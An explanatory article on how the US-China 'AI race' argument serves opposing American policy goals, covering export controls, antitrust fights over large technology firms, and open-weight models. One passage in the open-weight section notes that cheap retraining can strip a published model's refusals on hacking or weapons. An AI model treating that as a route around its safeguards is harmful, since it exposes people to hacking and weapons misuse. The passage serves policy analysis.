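# How the "AI race" argument is used by groups with opposing AI policy goals

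## What race framing is and how it entered American AI policy

The "AI race" argument holds that the United States and China are competing to lead in artificial intelligence, that one of them will win, and that American policy should ensure it is the United States. Politicians of both parties, company executives, defense officials and researchers have made the argument since about 2017, in congressional hearings, lobbying papers and newspaper advertisements. Many of them use it to support opposing policies. Some say the country must shield its largest technology companies to win, while others say it must break them up. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI runs on, cites the race when it asks the government to let it sell chips to China, and Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, cites it when asking the government to stop such sales. Most people who invoke China want American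 AI development to go faster, but some want it to go slower.

Race framing means presenting AI policy as a contest that one country will win, and judging each policy by whether it helps to win. This is a stronger idea than rivalry because a race ends with a winner and a loser, whereas two countries can compete in car-making for a century without anyone expecting a final result.

### Frames and coalitions

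The word "frame" comes from the study of news and politics. In 1993, the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely cited definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a diagnosis of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy.

A frame can emphasize some facts over others without saying anything false. Chinese companies do build advanced AI models, and American companies do compete with them. When the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, an American could have noticed that anyone was free to download and run it, or asked what it would do to the price of AI for schools and small firms. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 (Liu and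 Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). That comparison emphasizes the builder's nationality. If nationality is what counts, the problem is that America is falling behind, and the remedy has to speed America up or hold China back.

Political opponents often offer rival frames. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, traces the term "framing contests" to the scholar Charlotte Ryan, who used it for struggles between activists and their adversaries. One defensive move on Ryan's list is to avoid restating the other side's frame, even to deny it. In Washington, opponents on AI policy have mostly adopted the same frame instead and disagreed about the right policy response. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".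 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the same senators for sensible regulation "that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law paper critical of the race argument, quotes all three as evidence that the frame is bipartisan.

Groups with opposing goals can share the race argument because it identifies a danger, that America will lose to China, without specifying which policy would avert it. To defend a particular policy, a speaker has to add a claim about how countries come to lead in AI. One speaker may claim that it takes very large companies with very large budgets, and another that it takes small companies free to challenge them. Speakers also differ on whether a lead comes from keeping chips at home or from selling them so widely that the rest of the world builds on American equipment. The groups' real disagreement is over these added claims, but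 speakers tend to argue for them much less than for the danger. Speakers also have a tactical reason to use the race argument. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

A coalition is a set of companies, officials, advocates and scholars who push for the same policy, whatever their reasons. Its members may frame the issue differently. The coalition that wanted to restrict chip sales to China included people who feared that China would build a world-changing AI first and people with a more ordinary worry about Chinese weapons. People on the other side of that dispute also used the race argument. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that at a conference in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called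 selling these chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled but saw an opportunity in spreading other American AI technology around the world. Each of them runs a company that stood to gain from the policy they preferred. That does not make either of them wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely whether the race justifies the policy.

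### The four parts of a race argument

Any race argument, however short, has four parts, though speakers often leave one or two unspoken:

1. **Who is racing.** Usually "America" and "China", although companies build nearly all the AI in question.
2. **What the goal is.** The thing that a country must reach or hold first in order to win, such as the best model, the most chips or the widest use.
3. **What falling behind would cost.** Lost wars, lost markets, a world that lives under Chinese rules, or something worse.
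4. **Which policy follows.** What the government should do, or stop doing, as a result.

An example from the defense industry has all four parts. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and that the country that most quickly and effectively built new technology into "war-fighting" would win. The racers are two militaries, the goal is to put AI into use in war, the consequence of falling behind is defeat, and the policy is a bigger Pentagon budget for AI. Scale sells to the Pentagon and won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022.

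The goal affects the policy more than the other three do. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* separates a military idea of winning from an economic one. Someone preparing for a war fought with AI weapons will want to guard the best American systems closely, even from friendly third countries, because those countries might let chips reach China or fail to keep out spies. Someone who thinks of AI as a commodity like oil will care about markets and supply, and may see a closely guarded system as a lost sale.

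Many speakers set the goal of the race at a particular level of AI, and three terms recur. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Newer models keep replacing older ones at the frontier, so a country that leads can fall behind within months. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, and the same paper suggests that the gap might be as wide as the one between people and frogs.

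Speakers do not keep to these meanings. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), reporting on an OpenAI policy paper, described superintelligence as the point at which AI can outperform the smartest humans, which is closer to what others call AGI. Since September 2026 the White House has used "superintelligence" as its name for artificial intelligence in general, so an American official who talks of leading in superintelligence in late 2026 may mean only chatbots and data centers.

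The word "race" fits some of these goals better than others. A contest to build the best frontier model starts again every few months, so nobody wins for good. A contest over diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology through an economy or the world, has market shares but no finish line. The race to AGI does have a finish line, but only under a chain of assumptions. AI systems that can do AI research would build better AI systems, which would then do the same, a process called recursive self-improvement. If that process ran fast enough, a country that started it a few months early might soon be years ahead. It could then hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could lastingly dominate all rivals. If any of these assumptions fails, for instance because the gains come slowly or spies pass the secrets to rivals within weeks, being second matters much less.

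Critics can dispute any of the four parts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) disputes who is racing. It states, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," and describes the race to AGI as one that mostly American companies run against each other. Deciding whether China is trying to win the same race requires evidence about China, and American speakers have often skipped that question.

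### How the argument spread, 2017 to 2021

The most direct study of who spread the argument is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Its subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US-China AI race. The paper traces the race story through the technology industry's dealings with government and examines which policies it served. Its main finding is that technology companies and investors used the story to advance policies ranging from export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) to military contracts and lighter regulation. It also concludes that the story misdescribes what China is doing, has crowded out other policies and has damaged cooperation between the two countries. Liu, a journalist who covers Chinese technology, summarized the work in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley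 sold Washington an AI race*, drawing on testimony, advertisements, company filings, grants and the movement of people between companies, foundations and government.

Transformer, which Hashim edits, is an online publication about AI. Its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu's article discloses these ties. The foundation focuses on global catastrophic risks and has long worried about advanced AI, so a finding that the race story hinders safety rules suits its concerns. But the article also reflects poorly on the foundation by naming it as one of the forces behind the Biden administration's version of the race.

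This kind of evidence is good for showing who used an argument and what they stood to gain. It is much weaker for showing whether the argument changed anything, since an official who already feared China might have made the same decision without hearing from any executive. Liu allows that some advocates sincerely believe the argument and have legitimate concerns. The order of events also matters, because the history of race framing does not begin with an American company.

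The race framing of AI in American policy begins in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. English-language accounts word the plan's aim for 2030 slightly differently. *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020) gives it as making China "the world leader" in AI, while Liu's article gives it as becoming "a world leader". Reading the plan as a bid to win a race depends on the first wording, which allows only one leader. Some Americans read it that way at once. The consultancy Booz Allen, a large defense contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", in a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

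In the same year, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, Altman warned American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. American intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a program, and one official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to the summary of the article in Kanchwala (2026), *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*. The public learned of the episode nine years later, so it cannot explain how the argument caught on. But by this account, an AI executive was making a complete race argument in 2017, with AGI as the goal and public money as the policy, when few people in Washington were thinking about AGI.

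Others used the argument to oppose regulation. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 about falling behind Chinese competitors. Defense officials used it to recruit technology companies. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked them to work with the military on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

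In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of an actual AI race from the danger of talking as if there were one, which people still confuse. Either could tempt developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or raise the risk of conflict. They wrote that the talk reflected real changes, as companies competed for a small pool of researchers and states such as China announced ambitious goals. But the talk could do harm by itself, because a government that believes it is in a race will act as though it is, and its rival will see that. They also asked what researchers could do in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2026 paper partly returns to this worry, with eight more years of American politics as evidence.

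Some ethicists noticed the warning, but it had little visible effect on policy. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, took it up and added that in less public discussions and in practice an AI race had "long since established itself". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, flagged the "AI arms race" in its 2019 report as an increasingly common way of seeing AI.

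The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence then gave the argument an official form. Congress created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its final report, in 2021, declared that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. Several of the companies represented on the commission could expect to gain sales from the extra spending. The export controls are harder to attribute to commercial interest, since they cost American equipment makers sales, and they influenced the next administration more than the other recommendations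 did.

### From slowing China to spreading American technology

Under President Biden, the goal became a lead over China in the most advanced AI and the chips it runs on, and the main policy was to slow China down. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The next month, the administration restricted China's access to those chips.

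Liu attributes this strategy partly to fear of AGI. Some of the officials behind the controls came from a small circle of institutions interested in AGI. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission. Open Philanthropy funded two think tanks in that circle, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. But the controls came out a month before ChatGPT, and by Liu's own account, key members of the administration grew worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. So the AGI argument probably did more to keep the controls in place and widen them than to start them.

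By 2024 the AGI version of the race argument was common in policy circles. It rests on the assumptions that AGI is close, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever gets there first will hold a lasting advantage. Amodei wrote of an "entente" of democracies that would scale up quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. In November 2024, seven years after Altman's reported pitch about a Chinese Manhattan Project that nobody could find, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

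Just before Biden left office, Axios reporters wrote that every private conversation with his senior officials "came back to China", and that the officials weighed every move to keep China from getting there first. The wording is the reporters' summary of background talks and no named official said it, but it fits the administration's policy.

President Trump kept the race argument but used it for a different policy goal. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that R1 showed how close the race was and that Trump had been right to drop an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. The day after the inauguration, Wang ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

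Several of the new officials did not believe that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Without AGI as a finish line, there is no single moment at which being ahead decides everything, and much of the case for denying China chips disappears. The contest is then over whose technology the world uses. Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack includes every layer from chips and data centers to models and applications. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI, and proposes to win it by removing regulation, building data centers faster and exporting American technology widely.

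Phenomenal World (2025), a publication on political economy, gives two reasons for the change that have little to do with AGI: American technology companies had reached the limits of what they could earn under the chip controls and were looking abroad, and the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Officials' business ties fit the first reason. Sacks had investments in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing director at Scale. Similar ties existed in the Biden years, when the influential voices came from a foundation and an AI company that wanted the controls.

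The shift was never complete, since the most advanced chips stayed under export controls. Liu judges the Trump strategy far less coherent than the one before it. By 2026, speakers could endorse both goals at once. In August of that year, Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which combines the Biden and Trump policies. Trump's own version of the race argument was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

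## Antitrust: whether breaking up large technology companies helps or hurts against China

American antitrust law forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out its rivals, and courts can break up a company that does. Around 2018, politicians in both parties began to talk about using the law against Google, Facebook, Amazon and Apple. One of the companies' defenses was a race argument, that China is building its own technology giants and they will replace the American ones if the United States weakens them.

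Critics use the name "national champion argument" for the claim that breaking up large technology companies would hurt America against China. A national champion is a large domestic company that a government shields from competition or regulation so that it can compete abroad. The companies seldom ask to be national champions, and usually ask only that the government not intervene. Their opponents make their own race argument, that America would lose to China by protecting monopolies. Both sides accept that China is a rival and that America should stay ahead of it, but they disagree about what kind of company produces new technology.

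### From Facebook's notes to the officials' letter

On April 10, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. During a break, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quoted the prepared answer to the question "Break Up FB?", which was "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." The notes didn't include a reason. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, came closer to giving one in 2019, in a remark that the AI Now Institute collected. Sandberg said people worried about the power of American technology companies but also about Chinese companies, which "are not going to be broken up."

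Mark Zuckerberg spent years courting the Chinese government to get Facebook access to its market before he became a critic (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2022). By 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, was paying a Republican consulting firm to attack its Chinese-owned competitor TikTok. The firm helped produce opinion articles by "concerned citizens" and placed them in local newspapers in key congressional districts. This reversal is a reason to doubt Meta's motives, but it has no bearing on whether a breakup would help Chinese companies.

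The argument became prominent in Congress in 2021. In June the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of bills aimed at the largest platforms. One would have stopped them from favoring their own products, and another would have made them share data and connect with rival services. Others would have limited their acquisitions and could have forced them to sell businesses that conflicted with running a platform. In September the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, responded with a paper opposing the bills. *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills* opens by describing the United States as "at a critical inflection point in its innovation race with China".

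On September 15, twelve former national security officials sent House leaders a letter that made much the same case. They included Leon Panetta, who had run both the Pentagon and the CIA, and Dan Coats, a former director of national intelligence. Axios obtained the letter and listed the signatories in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The officials wrote that China used its policies to "create and support 'national champion' technology companies", and that a law that broke up American giants but left Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba alone could impede the innovation that kept America ahead. They asked Congress to study the security effects before going further.

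The officials raise two worries in the letter. TechNet, a technology industry group, published extracts in which they warned that the bills would "degrade critical R&D priorities" and might put sensitive American data "in the hands of Beijing". The worry about data is concrete, since a law that makes Google or Facebook open its systems to competitors might open them to a Chinese competitor. But Congress could address it by excluding companies under Chinese control and keeping the rest of the bill. The worry about research would apply to any breakup, however carefully Congress drafted the law, because it depends on the claim that very large companies do the research that matters. That is an economic claim, and the officials' careers in intelligence don't give them special authority on it.

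Axios reported that several signatories had joined the boards of organizations that took money from, or worked for, companies such as Google and Amazon. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico then found that all twelve had ties to organizations that the large technology companies funded or had links with. Such ties are weaker than being paid to sign, and a former defense secretary may sincerely fear China. But the officials were asking for a delay, which helped the companies because that Congress had about fifteen months left to act.

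The letter also left out the Chinese government's crackdown on its own technology companies. Beijing had stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, and in the week of the letter the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators wanted to break up Ant's Alipay app. This undercuts Sandberg's claim that nobody would break up Chinese companies, but it is not good evidence that Beijing believes in competition. Some scholars cited by the AI Now Institute read the crackdown as the state using antitrust law to bring private companies into line with its industrial plans.

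In April 2022 another group of former officials asked Congress for a security review of the bills, in a letter that TechNet also promoted. Russia had invaded Ukraine two months earlier, and these officials sought the same policy as the earlier group but cited a different adversary, stressing Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. Other former security officials backed the bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *National security bigwigs split over bills targeting Amazon, Apple, and Google*. The article quotes Hal Singer, an antitrust economist who works with Democrats on technology bills, as saying that the opponents were "just carrying water for Amazon and disguising it as national security."

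None of the platform bills became law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved its own version of the ban on self-favoring in January 2022, but neither chamber held a floor vote on it, and the bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2023. The AI Now Institute lists the arms race among the key arguments against the package. It is hard to tell how much that argument contributed to the outcome, since the companies also lobbied on privacy, security and convenience for customers. At least one legislator outside the industry's usual allies, the senior Democratic senator Dianne Feinstein, took up the national security argument.

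### Monopoly as the way to lose

Tim Wu, a Columbia law professor who later advised President Biden on competition policy, wrote the first full reply to Facebook. In *Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'* (The New York Times, 2018), he conceded that China's technology sector was growing with state support and that, by one count, eight of the world's twenty largest technology companies were Chinese. (The CCIA paper used almost the same count, nine of twenty, to support the opposite conclusion.) But Wu thought America had already faced the same choice with Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, and had won by taking action against its own dominant companies.

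In Wu's account, the Japanese government promoted NEC, which made mainframe computers, and never broke up NTT, the country's telephone monopoly. The American government put IBM through thirteen years of antitrust investigation and trial and split AT&T into eight companies in 1984. Both actions weakened leading American companies while they were competing with Japan, but they also let young companies grow without fear that a monopolist would crush them. Microsoft and Lotus built a software industry, Apple and others sold personal computers, and CompuServe and America Online connected people to networks. Japan, still backing mainframes, was late to enter these markets.

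After the officials' letter, the American Economic Liberties Project (2021) and four other advocacy groups wrote to the same House leaders. They accused large technology companies of putting shareholders ahead of the country, noting that Apple makes most of its products in China and that Google worked on a censored search engine for the Chinese market until employees and human rights groups objected. The groups also used competition with China as an argument against protecting these companies. They wrote that America can never beat China at size, because a Chinese monopoly starts with more than a billion customers and a state that directs its research. In their view, America's advantage is open competition, which protecting monopolies would sacrifice. They added that relying on a few giant companies gives Chinese spies large, concentrated targets.

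The groups' main example is TikTok, which they said "wouldn't exist" if Facebook had not killed Vine, an American app for short videos. The example is weaker than it sounds, because Twitter owned Vine and decided to close it in 2016. Facebook may have hurt Vine, but nobody can say that a healthy Vine would have kept a well-funded Chinese competitor out of the market. The groups had also accused the former officials of "faulty assumptions". ITIF's *Open Letter to Speaker Pelosi and Minority Leader McCarthy* (2022) in turn accused the groups of resting their case on "several faulty assumptions", starting with the idea that platforms almost never put national security first.

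Lina Khan made the most developed case against relying on national champions in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, a speech at the Carnegie Endowment in March 2024. At the time she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, and was suing Amazon and Meta, so she had her own agenda to defend. She began with the example of a Louisiana factory destroyed by a spark in 2021. It was the only plant in North America making black powder, which the military uses in artillery shells and Tomahawk missiles. Khan said that concentrated production concentrates risk. She also argued that a national champion's loyalties are a risk, because it has shareholders and profit targets and may depend on China, the country it is supposed to beat.

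Khan's example of divided loyalty was Boeing. In 1997 Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, its last American competitor in passenger jets, at a time when a White House adviser described it as a "de facto national champion". Boeing also lobbied Congress to end the yearly review of China's trading rights so that it could sell more planes there. Khan said China made its orders depend on American policy, such as whether the United States held back warships from the Taiwan Strait. If her account is right, a company that the government protected for the sake of the rivalry with China gave China a way to put pressure on the United States.

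In February 2025, just after leaving office, Khan applied the argument to AI. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had shaken Silicon Valley, and the investor Marc Andreessen was calling it a Sputnik moment. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan (2025) called it a canary in the coal mine instead. American giants had said for years that the best AI required enormous spending and that the government should therefore protect them from competition. A Chinese company had now challenged them "on the cheap", despite a ban on selling it the best chips. Khan saw this as what happens to companies that stay dominant by buying competitors and walling off their markets.

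Both sides of the antitrust debate cited DeepSeek, which makes it poor evidence for either. A Brookings (2025) article, like Khan's, took it as a reason for more competition at home. *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (Jamison, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that antitrust officials had little to fix, because a newcomer had got past barriers that the Biden administration thought insurmountable. Google cited DeepSeek as proof that its own market was competitive. Jamison and Google are right that a newcomer got in, but it did so from China, where American monopolists have much less power over who can raise money or find customers. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence of how easily an American newcomer could do the same.

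### IBM, AT&T and Boeing as evidence

Economists have argued for decades about whether monopoly or competition produces more innovation, a dispute known as the Schumpeter–Arrow debate. Joseph Schumpeter held that large companies with market power can afford research and can count on profiting from it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist has less to gain from a new product, because some of its sales will replace sales of the company's existing products. Khan illustrates Arrow's point with Kodak. A Kodak engineer invented the first portable digital camera in the 1970s, but the company was slow to sell it, partly to protect its existing business.

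Khan compromises between the two, arguing that monopolies are good at small improvements while breakthroughs come from outsiders. In the Carnegie speech she said that "significant research" supported this, but none of the speech's 24 footnotes cites that research. Wu cites no studies either, so their case rests mainly on the historical examples.

The AT&T breakup is the best of these precedents, because the Pentagon made a national security case against it at the time. Noah Phillips, a Republican FTC commissioner, described the dispute in a speech published as *Championing Competition* (2020). Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defense secretary, told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was "the most important communication net we have to service our strategic systems". He publicly opposed the breakup and urged the attorney general to drop the case. The Justice Department went ahead,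 but the 1982 settlement met the security concern by requiring the new regional telephone companies to share a single point of contact, called Bellcore, to coordinate them in a national emergency. That arrangement does not address the worry about innovation that officials raised in 2021.

IBM is a harder case to use. The Justice Department dropped its suit in 1982 without breaking the company up, so any benefit came from IBM behaving more cautiously while the government was watching. Wu's story is plausible, but America and Japan differed in many ways, and antitrust doesn't explain everything that went right in one and wrong in the other. Japanese stock and property prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and the American internet grew out of Pentagon-funded research.

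Both sides cite Europe. Khan said that Europe's protected champions fell behind and that everyone has forgotten them, while Phillips observed that Europe has always had tougher competition law and is still looking for a way to compete in technology. Khan also criticized Boeing for spending less on research than its only rival, Airbus, but Airbus is itself one of the most successful national champions anywhere. European governments created it around 1970 and supported it for decades so that it could compete with American companies. The Boeing merger is good evidence that a company without domestic competition can decline, but not that national champions always lose.

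Nvidia is another example that has become less convincing over time. In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs its competitors rely on, and the companies gave up the deal. Khan noted in 2024 that both were thriving and concluded that "Choosing competition works." But Nvidia went on to dominate AI chips, and by 2026 Khan was recalling complaints from her time at the FTC that it had become a "core gatekeeper". Stopping the merger may well have kept Arm's designs open to others, but it did not produce a competitive market in AI chips.

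In AI itself, Khan's best evidence is the transformer, the design on which nearly all modern language models rest. Google researchers published it in 2017, but it took companies such as OpenAI to show what it could do. This case fits neither theory neatly, because a giant made the breakthrough and outsiders turned it into a new kind of product. The outsiders also depended on giants. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. A defender of the giants can say that the challengers would have gone nowhere without them. Khan would reply that challengers should not have to depend on the companies they threaten. Both will be partly right as long as the best models need billions of dollars' worth of computing, and examples from the mainframe era cannot settle how much of that money has to come from a handful of companies.

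### The Google search case

In August 2024 federal district judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. For more than a decade Google had paid billions to phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In November the Justice Department proposed remedies that included making Google sell its Chrome browser and its investments in AI companies. A day later ITIF (2024) objected that the plan would mean "tying the hands of one of America's leading AI companies" while it faced competition from China.

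Google representatives met officials from the new administration's Justice Department in early 2025 and asked them to back away from a breakup, citing national security, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Sisco and Alba's *Google urges Trump DoJ to reverse course on breaking up company*. A Google spokesperson also said on the record that the proposals "would harm the American economy and national security," in a Reuters story carried by China Daily.

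By mid-March the department had dropped the forced sale of AI investments, the law firm Mintz (2025) reported. This was the closest the race argument came to a visible win in the case, but there was also an ordinary argument about competition. Anthropic, one of the small companies that antitrust is supposed to help, had told the court in February that a forced sale of Google's stake in it would depress its market value and hurt its ability to develop new products. The department kept its demand for the sale of Chrome. Bloomberg Government's *Google, DOJ Go Back to Court to Fight Over Search Monopoly* described "extraordinary alignment" on curbing the technology giants between the Trump and Biden administrations, both of which also wanted to beat China.

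Before the hearing, which ran from April 22 to May 9, Google argued publicly against the DOJ's proposed remedies in *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership*. Google wrote, "We're in a fiercely competitive global race with China," and said the proposals would "hamstring how we develop AI". It also warned that separating Chrome from Google's security systems would create cybersecurity and even national security risks.

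*DOJ's extreme proposals will hurt consumers and America's tech leadership*, Google's summary of the hearing, dealt mostly with privacy, browsers and security, but its case on innovation rested on incentives. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that making the company share its search data would be a "de facto divestiture" of search. Kevin Murphy, a University of Chicago economist, found that forced sharing would lead competitors to clone Google when they might otherwise have built something different. Google had spent $49 billion on research and development the year before, and said it would have less reason to spend if others could take the results. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't depend on China. Competition with China makes a wrong decision more harmful, but it doesn't show that giving Google's competitors less data would increase American innovation.

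On September 2, 2025, Mehta ruled that Google could keep Chrome and Android and go on paying companies to carry its products. But it could no longer sign exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome or its Gemini AI app, and it had to share some search data with qualified competitors. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) summarizes the outcome as limits on Google's conduct without a breakup. In December, a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) covered the detailed terms of the judgment.

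Google thus avoided the breakup that it had called a threat to American leadership. In the introduction to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's September *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta writes that the plaintiffs "overreached" in seeking Chrome and Android because Google had not used either to impose its illegal restraints, and that a ban on payments would have severely harmed phone makers and browser companies. Neither the introduction nor the account of the two sides' proposals that follows mentions China or a race, and no heading in the table of contents refers to national security or foreign competition. AI matters a great deal in the opinion, but as a domestic threat to Google. Tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. Mehta wrote that he approached the task with "a healthy dose of humility", and he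 was wary of predicting where that shift would lead.

An earlier case went much the same way. The FTC had won an injunction against Qualcomm, which makes modem chips for phones, over how it licensed its patents. The Justice Department, unusually, sided with Qualcomm against the FTC, and the Defense Department warned that the injunction would weaken America against China in 5G wireless technology. The appeals court cited those concerns when it paused the injunction. The judges who later decided the appeal also ruled for Qualcomm, but, as Phillips noted, on antitrust grounds alone. He agreed with the result and thought that antitrust should protect competition and leave national security to the laws written for it. So far, judges have kept closer to that division than the companies' lobbyists or their critics in Congress have.

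### Chinese models and American champions in 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved from search engines to the AI industry itself. In a July interview with the economist Paul Krugman, published as *Lina Khan on AI and More*, Khan described a conflict of interest. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell the cloud computing that AI models run on, and they also own or invest in the companies that make the models. A cheaper, more efficient model benefits customers but may reduce the cloud companies' computing revenue. Krugman linked this to the race, saying that American businesses alarmed by their AI bills were turning to Chinese models. Khan raised the conflict as a question about incentives and did not measure it. Cloud companies also compete on price, which works against that incentive.

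Krugman also worried that if a Chinese company or a small American one built a better model, Washington might keep it out in the name of national security and write rules that favored the giants. Khan called this "a huge concern" and pointed to how hard technology executives were working to win favor with the White House. Such a policy would go beyond what Facebook or Google had asked for, since they only wanted the government not to break them up. Even Krugman, while arguing that monopoly was helping China, said "I sometimes hate that everything gets formulated in terms of competition with China". Antitrust law has also entered the AI debate as a possible obstacle to laboratories that want to agree among themselves to slow down.

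## Open-weight models: publishing or restricting them to stay ahead

Many of the cheap Chinese models that American businesses turned to in 2026 are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models. Americans who want their country to lead in AI disagree about whether publishing weights helps. Some expect the lead to go to the country whose models everyone else builds on, so they want American companies to publish theirs. Others think that published American models arm China, or that published Chinese models will leave American companies dependent on Beijing.

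### What publishing weights allows

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training, plus some fairly ordinary code to run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. This lets them watch for misuse, refuse requests, close accounts and retire a model. A company that publishes its weights gives up these powers. Users can run the model on their own machines without having to send their data to the developer, and they can train it further for their own purposes. After DeepSeek published R1, the American search company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions on topics that Beijing censors and released the result as R1 1776.

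The same kind of retraining can remove a model's refusals to help with hacking or weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for one strong Chinese model. A developer also can't take a release back, because strangers hold copies that they can rename, alter and pass on. It can only attach a license, which a hostile user will ignore. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter signed by more than 200 companies and organizations, companies that favor openness concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

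### Openness as a way to win

Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known early case for publishing models to stay ahead in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, released on July 23, 2024 with a new version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. (Many people call open-weight models "open source", although their makers seldom publish the training data.) Some Americans wanted companies to keep models closed so that China could not have them, but Zuckerberg argued that China would get them anyway, because a model fits on a thumb drive and technology companies are bad at stopping spies. He predicted that closed development would leave the leading models to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", while startups, universities and small businesses went without. He also warned that America might not lead at all.

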